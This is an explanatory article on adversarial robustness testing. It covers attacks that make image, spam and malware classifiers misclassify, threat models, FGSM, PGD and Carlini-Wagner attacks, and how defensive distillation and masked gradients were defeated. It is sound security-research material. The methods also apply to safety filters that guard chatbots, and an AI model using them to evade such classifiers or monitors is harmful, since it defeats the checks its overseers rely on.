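# Building and Breaking Neural Network Classifiers: How Attackers and Defenders Test Robustness

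## Why classifiers are tested by attack, and why the order of moves matters

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, photographs by the kind of object they show, or messages to a chatbot into acceptable and forbidden ones. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using examples labeled with the correct class. The trained classifier is usually accurate on new inputs of the same kind, but it often fails on inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Since 2013, researchers have proposed many classifiers meant to resist such inputs, and have published attacks that defeated most of them. The main difficulty is telling a robust classifier from one that has only been tested against weak attacks.

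Attackers exploit the way a network computes its answers. An image classifier takes a list of pixel brightnesses and outputs one number per class. The softmax function converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A spam filter has only two classes, so it can use a single score g(x) and label a message as spam if the score is above a threshold and as legitimate if it is below.

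Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. For a picture of a panda, a "panda" score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss rises when one number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. During training, those numbers are the weights, and the training procedure adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which has one slope per pixel. The slopes show the attacker which pixels to brighten and which to darken to lower the correct class's score.

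### Adversarial examples, from spam to photographs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or created to make a classifier misclassify it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use the term in this broad sense in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It includes malware that an author may change freely as long as it still does its damage. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the narrower definition common in work on images, in which the altered input must be so close to a real one that the two look identical to a person.

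*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject to spam filtering in 2004 and calls it a misconception, found in many papers, that it began with the first results on deep image networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested a filter that adds up the evidence from single words by letting a simulated spammer insert up to 20 extra words per message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages without the extra words and all 481 with them. The researchers then built a filter that anticipated the spammer's best strategy, which missed 93. When both sides kept adapting, the contest never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that they no longer helped the spammer, who dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

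Those filters were simple, and for some years one could hope that more complicated classifiers would be harder to fool. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, using the gradient of the detector's score. The detectors scored each file from its counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. When a linear detector was set to block 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past it. A linear detector's score is a weighted sum of the counts, so its gradient is the same for every file, and the attack simply raised the most heavily weighted keyword to its limit before moving to the next. More complicated detectors held out longer, but not for good reasons.

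The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choosing. One of their networks misread only 1.64% of handwritten digits in an ordinary test. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black to white is 1, reduced its accuracy to zero on the digits they altered. Random noise of nearly twice that size produced an error rate of 0%. This means the damaging inputs near an image are so rare that random changes hardly ever produce one, yet the directed search found one every time. Digits altered for one model also fooled other models, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took such results to suggest that a classifier can score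 very well on a test set without having learned the concepts behind the labels.

### A round of defence and attack

In ordinary testing, the tester runs the classifier on held-out labelled examples and counts the correct answers. The examples don't depend on the classifier. Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, shows how testing by attack differs by changing one line of code. Instead of evaluating the model on x_test, the tester evaluates it on A(x_test, model), where A is the attack. Because the attack takes the model as an input, every new model brings new test data. Dalvi and colleagues had noticed the same thing about spam. They wrote that methods for data that drift over time do not solve the problem, because those methods don't account for drift that depends on the classifier.

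Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a tester who tries a million has slightly under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker isn't limited to those odds, because they can search for the failure instead of sampling at random.

A round begins when a group publishes a defence, meaning a classifier, or an addition to one, that it proposes as resistant to adversarial examples. The group also reports the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under certain attacks. Other researchers rebuild or download the defence, work out why the known attacks fail, and try to design one that succeeds. Their results show whether the reported figure holds up, and the next proposal builds on them. Defences often fail at this stage. Of 13 defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning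 conference, Carlini counts seven as broken, two as correct and four as outside the scope of the re-evaluation.

Defenders sometimes work through several rounds of attack and defence themselves. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) describes a defence against attackers who submit inputs to a classifier, read the scores and keep any changes that move the scores in the direction they want. The defence adjusts the scores slightly to lead these attackers in the wrong direction. Under attack, the classifier still got 81.36% of inputs right. When the researchers then assumed that attackers knew about the defence and searched in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 57.31%. A revised version with a smoother misleading pattern kept accuracy at about 76%.

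That last number deserves some suspicion because the attacks behind it were designed to defeat the earlier version of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires an adaptive attack to be constructed after the defence is completely specified, and to take the new version into account if the defenders change it. Researchers were still testing this kind of defence in October 2026, when *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tested a new proposal alongside the 2022 one.

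### A game with two filters and two attacks

An invented game shows why it matters who moves last. The defender can use filter A or B, and the attacker can use attack a or b. The table gives the probability that the attack succeeds.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attack b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose the defender installs either filter A or filter B, and the attacker sees which one it is before choosing an attack. The attacker uses attack a against filter A and attack b against filter B, and succeeds 90% of the time in either case. Now suppose a tester picks attack a in advance, because it is the well-known one, and tries it on filter B, where it succeeds 10% of the time. The tester can truthfully report that the filter stopped 90% of attacks, even though attack b would still succeed against it 90% of the time.

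*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines a pure Nash equilibrium as a classifier and an attack that are each a best response to the other. The table contains no such pair, because the defender would rather switch whenever the attack matches the filter, and the attacker would rather switch whenever it does not.

The defender can do better by choosing at random and keeping the outcome secret. If the defender uses A with probability p, attack a succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8p and attack b with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. The attacker will use whichever attack is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by making the two probabilities equal, with p = 1/2. Both attacks then succeed half the time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) works through a similar case with actual data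 points. Each of its two classifiers errs on a quarter of the points without an attack and on all of them under attack. Choosing between the two by coin flip reduces the error under attack to three quarters. The example also shows the tester's mistake. If the attacker commits to always pushing the contested points the same way, the defender can pick the classifier that does better against that attack and reduce the error to one half.

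The 50% in the invented game, though, assumes that the attacker gets a single try and that a and b are the only attacks. If the filter is drawn afresh each time and the attacker gets five tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. If somebody finds a third attack that beats both filters 80% of the time, the coin flip becomes nearly worthless.

Real filters can produce payoffs almost as lopsided as the invented ones. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu padded a short spam message with common English words and sent a thousand versions to each of two filters that had both caught the original. With 200 added words, all thousand got past SpamBayes as legitimate mail, while CRM114 caught every one. A tester who had only CRM114 might have concluded that the attack was useless.

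Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured such tables on a large scale, with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. Their attacker prepares altered images on a stand-in model and then submits them to the target. Either model may be an ordinary one or one that its makers have hardened against attack. For one of the attacks, on a standard set of small pictures named CIFAR-10, the target's error rates came out like this:

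| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared on an ordinary model | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| Prepared on a hardened model | 29.82% | 29.47% |

The attack raised the hardened targets' error rate only from 12.28% to 15.68%, mostly because it was prepared on the wrong kind of model. Existing comparisons had used only ordinary stand-in models, and Fenaux and colleagues found that this could understate the damage to hardened classifiers by a factor of up to 3.73.

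Defenders gained little by hiding whether they had hardened the target. Knowing this helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and never by more than 1.04 percentage points. That is a weak argument for secrecy, but it covers only this one fact about the defence. An attacker who learned how the defence worked might gain much more.

A defence should therefore be judged with the attacker moving second. This also matches practice, since a deployed filter stays fixed while people try inputs on it. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* objects that a real attacker needs effort and extra queries to discover a defender's strategy. That does delay attackers, but a defence that passes a test only because the attacker doesn't know its strategy may fail once the attacker learns it. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should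 stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. By that rule, a defender may hide the random values a defence draws each time it runs, but not the fact that it uses randomness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats tests against an attacker unaware of the defence as only a sanity check, because they are not hard to pass. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly treats attacks that ignore the defence as a baseline for testing a deployed language model.

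### What the attacker can see, and what a failed attack proves

Attackers who move second differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the weights, and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek described an early version of the black-box attack for spam filters. They thought it unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge, so their attacker instead learns enough about the filter to build an attack. White-box and black-box attackers can both react to the defender's choice, but an attacker who works on a stand-in model and submits the result once has to guess what the defender chose.

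Test results are summarised by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy, the share that it still gets right after the attack. Neither is much use alone. For example, a classifier that answers "panda" to everything is useless, even though no change to its input can alter its answer. Making a classifier more resistant to attack also usually lowers its clean accuracy. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, the hardened CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.72% clean accuracy, compared with 94.02% for the ordinary ones.

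Clean accuracy can be measured by counting correct answers, but robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on every change the attacker is permitted to make. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels all permitted versions of it correctly. A single misclassified version proves that the image is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, since the search may have missed one.

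Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 350 of those. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true value on these images could be anywhere from 50% down to zero. If a better attack defeats another 200 images, the figure drops to 30%, and no later attack can raise it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. For the same reason, a tester who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them.

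An early test of PDF detectors by Biggio and colleagues gave a bound on robustness that was far too generous. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other detectors, but this was because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless files. This gave the search a direction again, and many more files got past the same networks.

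Putting more effort into a single attack method can still leave robustness overestimated. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a very intensive version of a standard gradient attack with an attack that works differently. On one digit classifier trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training), the new attack gave a robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points lower.

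A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that no permitted change to an input alters the classifier's answer. Such proofs exist for some networks, mostly ones designed with the proof in mind. When Carlini and colleagues surveyed them in 2019, the proofs covered only small changes on large image classifiers and held only for the particular inputs checked. The best defences without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better, but those estimates were upper bounds, and their accuracy depended on how strong the attacks used to test them were.

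## Stating what a defence is supposed to withstand

Two testers who assume different attackers can correctly measure very different robust accuracies for the same classifier. A threat model fixes these assumptions in advance by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, because without one it is often unclear what experiment could contradict the defender's claim. If a defender claims resistance to changes of one kind and size, a researcher who fools the classifier with some other change has learned something useful about it but has not refuted the claim.

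### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong answer, for example if it reads a stop sign as a speed limit. Every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one, so a defence tends to look better when its makers test it only against targeted attacks. Some errors may not matter, since a malware author, for example, usually gains nothing when a detector flags a harmless program.

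Attackers differ in how much they know about the model they attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tests defences for language models, separates black-box attackers who can read the model's scores from those who see only its final answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* states that the attacker should, at a minimum, know the network's architecture and training algorithm and be able to send it inputs.

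A limit on queries can be realistic, since the owner of a website can restrict how many images one account submits. The rules of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, a contest for image classifiers, allowed 1,000 queries per image. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks often need far more, and that over 100,000 is not unusual. A classifier that withstands 1,000 queries may therefore fail against an attacker who can make more, so a claim of robustness has to include the query limit.

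Limits on an attacker's computing power are harder to justify, because an attacker who has the weights works on their own machines, where the defender can't enforce a limit. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can take 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. *Obfuscated Gradients* similarly argues that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds rather than one. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for problems as hard as those behind modern cryptography, which no existing computer can solve, but not for a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can beat in a day.

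### Measuring the size of a change

For images, the permitted change is usually a limit on a norm, which is a way of reducing a list of changes to one number. A colour image stores three whole numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to these numbers, then

- the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|;
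- the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …);
- the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + ….

An L-infinity limit of 8/255 means that the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change every value at once, and a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. With 17 choices for each, a typical picture has roughly 10 to the power 3,780 permitted versions, so a tester cannot try them all and has to search among them.

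The usual L2 limit for these pictures is 0.5, which lets an attacker move one number by 127 steps or every number by about 2. The usual L1 limit, 12, lets an attacker move twelve numbers from one end of the scale to the other, or all of them by a single step. None of these limits allows every change that another allows. For example, moving every number by 8 steps is allowed under the L-infinity limit but has an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit.

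A limit can also be too large to be a meaningful test. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an L-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### What a defender may keep secret

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but not the design. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker must not be able to work out the key by sending queries.

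A defence might add one fixed, secret list of random numbers to a network's output. An attacker who knows what the output should have been can recover the list by subtracting that from the actual output. Using new random numbers for each input avoids this weakness. A network's design is also a poor secret to rely on, because replacing it means building and training another network.

*Omni* (2020) describes a defence that combines several "unexpected" models, chosen so that an attacker will not anticipate them. Its threat model assumes that the attacker knows the defence, but excludes adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. The attacker is therefore not allowed to use that knowledge.

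### Whether real attackers make tiny changes

A threat model can be exact and still not describe any real attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to well over fifty papers. Nearly all the defence papers they surveyed gave the attacker a random test image and allowed only a small change to it, often citing security as the reason.

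Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by which inputs they can submit. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping and borders. Someone walking past a guard in disguise needs a face that looks real, though it need not resemble their own. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and a thief unlocking a stolen phone can show the camera anything. The researchers looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down than compute a subtle pattern for it.

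They also tested the objection on a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its stated L-infinity limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background and left each digit legible, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled it, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Hardening a model can make this easier, because it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. Against the CIFAR-10 models that Fenaux and colleagues tested, an attacker would need, on average, about 8 tries on a hardened model and 17 on an ordinary one.

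Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed with the others about how much such errors matter. He argued that defenders should estimate how often attackers will appear, since assuming they never will is too optimistic and assuming they always will is too pessimistic. In one published comparison, a hardened model was worth its extra mistakes only if attackers of the stated kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. The test used a ten-step attack, and a stronger one would probably raise that threshold.

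Goodfellow also co-wrote the best-known reply, the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues. They concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined problem on which defenders can make progress. A program can instantly check whether an altered image stayed within 8/255, whereas a person has to judge whether a picture still "looks real". They also argue that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers.

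That second argument holds when a realistic attacker could also make the small changes. The pirate with the boxing match can crop the picture or change its pixels slightly, and so could use any small change that fools the detector. The argument is weaker for malware, where the attacker can't set the detector's inputs directly, and for attackers who know little about the model. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban someone after the first forbidden upload, which would give an attacker little chance to search for a change that works.

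Defending against changes within an exact size limit has proved hard. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than reported, and computing the true robustness is intractable in general. Those corrections were possible because the limits were exact, so anyone could confirm that the new adversarial examples stayed within them. Small norm limits are therefore a reasonable first test. Failing it is bad news for most uses, but passing it is much less informative, and a contest announced later in 2018 dropped the size limit.

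### When the attacker makes another kind of change

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers on adversarial examples of one kind and tested them on six others, including warped images, artificial fog and artificial snow. A score of 100 meant doing as well as the best network trained on the test attack itself. A classifier trained on L-infinity attacks with a limit of 4 steps scored 72.1 against L-infinity attacks and averaged 42.3 against the unfamiliar ones. Raising the training limit to 16 steps lifted the first score to 89.1 but lowered the second to 37.5. An ordinary network scored 14.0 on the unfamiliar attacks, so the training did help against them, but strengthening it past a certain point helped only against the attack used in training.

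The gap was still there in July 2026, when Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences with several attacks for each norm. These are robust accuracies for five of them, at the limits described above:

| Trained against | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (one of the strongest) | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| L-infinity (ResNet-18) | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
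| L2 (ResNet-18) | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

The two ResNet-18 rows make the cleanest comparison, because the networks share a design and come from the same research group. Switching from L-infinity to L2 training lowered the result in the first column by 13 points and raised the one in the last by 39. Part of the reason is that the L1 attacker can change a few numbers completely, while the L-infinity network was trained only on changes of at most 8 steps.

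Varying only how much an attacker may alter an input can also change a defence's results. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained against alterations of one size perform substantially worse against other sizes. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L-infinity limit on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all ten defences moved by at least two places in the ranking.

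An attacker who can pick whichever norm works best is harder still to resist. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) measures this with union accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under each of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, its defence had the highest union accuracy of the three compared, at 18.23%. Its accuracy against L1 attacks alone was 28.40%.

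Some newer papers report defences that transfer much better to attacks they weren't built for. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes one that cleans each image before classifying it, and reports robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 65.11% for L1 and 73.57% for L2, though the defence was built for neither. Attackers who have studied the cleaning step need to test those figures. Carlini and colleagues warn that such steps can hide the gradient from an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

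Norms don't cover visible changes such as coloured shapes laid over a photograph. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on images masked in this way. After training, the networks could handle new arrangements of shapes but not new colours. Six people who saw masked images stayed above 93% accuracy at every mask strength.

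Comparisons with people need careful reading. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used pairs drawn from four hardened classifiers to generate 1,008 images that the two classifiers in a pair labelled differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, since exactly one classifier in each pair could agree with a person's choice. The more informative result is that none of the four stood out, although their robust accuracies ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. Seventeen other hardened classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

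### A vague claim and a testable one

A claim of robustness can't be tested fairly unless it limits what the attacker may do. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) rightly gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, but it also permits "arbitrary modifications" to the input. Taken literally, this lets the attacker replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, which no classifier could withstand. Testers must therefore choose a limit themselves, and the defender can then object to their choice.

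If a defence may decline to answer, its score also depends on how declined inputs are counted. Suppose that after an attack on 1,000 images a classifier labels 500 correctly, declines 300 and gets 200 wrong. Its robust accuracy is 50% if declining counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 71% if the declined images are left out. The right rule depends on the use. A mail filter can safely hold back a doubtful attachment, but a self-driving car must still act when it is unsure of a road sign. The 2018 contest used the strict rule, giving the attacker a win whenever a model failed to classify a legitimate input. For a filter that guards a language model, success also depends on what the model then answers.

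If declining to classify an input counts as success, a classifier that declines every input gets a perfect score. The claim must therefore include a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the defence wrongly blocks. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless images a day would block 10,000 of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how the results on clean inputs change as the rejection rule gets stricter, so that nobody can choose one favourable setting for the attack and another for normal use.

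Here is an invented claim of the vague kind, with a version that someone could test:

| | Vague claim | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "Images" | A published list of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Attacker's goal | "Fooling the classifier" | Any wrong class |
| Knowledge | "A realistic attacker" | Code, weights, training data and rejection rule |
| Permitted changes | "Imperceptible" | At most 8/255 in the L-infinity norm |
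| Queries and computing | Not stated | No limit |
| Harmless inputs | "Hardly affected" | At most 1% declined, at least 88% classified correctly |
| Declining to answer | "Rejects suspicious inputs" | A success on an altered image, a false positive on an unaltered one |
| Result | "Highly robust" | A wrong class on at most 400 of the 1,000 images under any permitted attack |

If the classifier gets 110 of the images wrong without an attack, an attacker can refute the testable version by finding permitted changes that make it misclassify 291 more. The defender can check each change by measuring it and running the classifier on the changed image.

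## Attacking with gradients and checking that the attack works

To refute a claim of robustness, an attacker has to search an enormous number of permitted changes to the input for ones that fool the classifier. Attackers usually use the gradient of the loss to guide this search, but some classifiers have useless gradients and are still easy to fool. So when an attack fails, a tester has to find out whether the classifier is robust or the attack is ineffective.

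### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier labels a CIFAR-10 picture "cat" if the weighted sum of the picture's 3,072 inputs is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314.

To push the total down, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, so all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96. If a cat picture has a total of 0.5, its total drops to −0.46 and the classifier labels it a dog.

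If coin flips decide which inputs go up and which go down, most of the effects cancel out. The shift averages zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 here. The total therefore moves by about 55 × 0.000314 = 0.017, which is too small to change the label from cat. The gap between directed and random changes is wider for larger pictures. A colour photograph 299 pixels square has 268,203 inputs, and a directed change to it has about 518 times the effect of a random one.

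*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* made this argument in 2014. It applies even to purely linear models, whereas a common guess at the time was that deep networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear. In one of the paper's experiments, a linear classifier told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A directed change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99%.

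### Three gradient attacks

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, which applies the linear recipe to a neural network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the original image, ε is the largest permitted change to any input, and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear two-class classifier under an L-infinity limit, but only an approximation on a neural network, where the gradient changes as the image changes. It still made one network misread 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

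Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every input by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any input that has gone past the limit back to it. This is the projection, written Π.
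4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point.

For example, if a pixel's original red value is 100, the limit is 8 and each step is 2, a random start might put the value at 103. While the slope stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the next step takes it back to 106. The fast gradient sign method can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

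Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much an attack's starting point matters. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that a few isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't carry over to a defence that interferes with the gradient.

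Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, approached the problem from the other side. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. For the L2 norm, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ(x′) among the other classes − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

The Z values are the logits, the raw numbers for each class that go into the softmax function. With κ set to 0, f is positive while another class has a higher logit than class t, and zero otherwise. A larger κ makes the attack continue until class t has the highest logit by a wide margin. The constant c sets how heavily the search weights fooling the classifier against keeping the change small.

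1. Write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w. The search then cannot produce an invalid image.
2. Pick a value of c and run gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps.
3. If the attack fails, raise c. If it succeeds, lower c to look for a smaller change. They repeated this 20 times for each image.
4. Round the pixels to whole brightness levels and check that the result still fools the classifier.

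Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier attacks had mostly used. Its slope averaged about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search. With a better f, the L2 attack and a related one that alters as few pixels as possible needed only a tenth to a half as much change as earlier attacks. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

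### How defensive distillation seemed to work

These attacks came out of one of the first well-known rounds of attack and defence, in which the defence was defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) based this defence on a method for compressing large networks into small ones. Defensive distillation uses a softmax that divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before converting the logits into scores. A high temperature makes the scores more even.

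The defender trains a network at a high temperature, then runs it on the training images and records its scores. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using these scores instead of the original labels. When the second network goes into use, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to produce a smoother classifier, whose scores change little when the input changes. They tested it with an attack that picks out influential pixels and changes them as much as the input range allows, altering up to 112 input values per image. They made 900 attempts on each network, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for each of 100 images. At a temperature of 100, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11%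 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points.

Distillation also reduced the gradients almost to zero for most CIFAR-10 test images. The number of images with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

### Why the gradients had vanished

This happens because the temperature changes after training. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner measured this on MNIST, where the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the trained network is used, the softmax no longer divides the logits by 100.

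Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than the wrong class. The wrong class then gets a softmax score of about 0.007. If the gap is 500, its score is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the score to zero. The gradients of the scores shrink in the same way and also become zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow.

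Lowering the distilled network's temperature from 100 to 1 hides its gradients but doesn't change its answer to any picture, because dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. Its adversarial examples are therefore in the same places at both temperatures.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used this to repair the attack. They divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient and simplified how the attack ranked pixels. The repaired attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. This difference doesn't show that distillation weakened the network, since they had adjusted the attack for distilled networks.

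Carlini and Wagner's newer attacks, which avoid the problem by using the logits directly, succeeded on every image. Distillation did raise the average L2 change these attacks needed, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but this was probably not the effect its designers had measured. In the designers' test on MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature over the same range and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the size of change their attack needed.

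They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They generated adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and raised κ so that the wrong class led by a wide margin. At κ = 40, all of them also fooled the distilled network. κ = 20 was enough to fool a second ordinary network.

The fast gradient sign method still failed against distilled networks after the attacker divided the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A tester who tried only this attack with only this fix would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

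### Three kinds of masked gradient

A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three ways a defence can do this and how an attacker can get around each.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong, often because the classifier includes a step such as rounding. A computer finds the gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes the classifier's answer layer by layer, and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of the layers together. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a slight change to a number usually doesn't change its rounded value, so a single rounding step makes the whole product zero.

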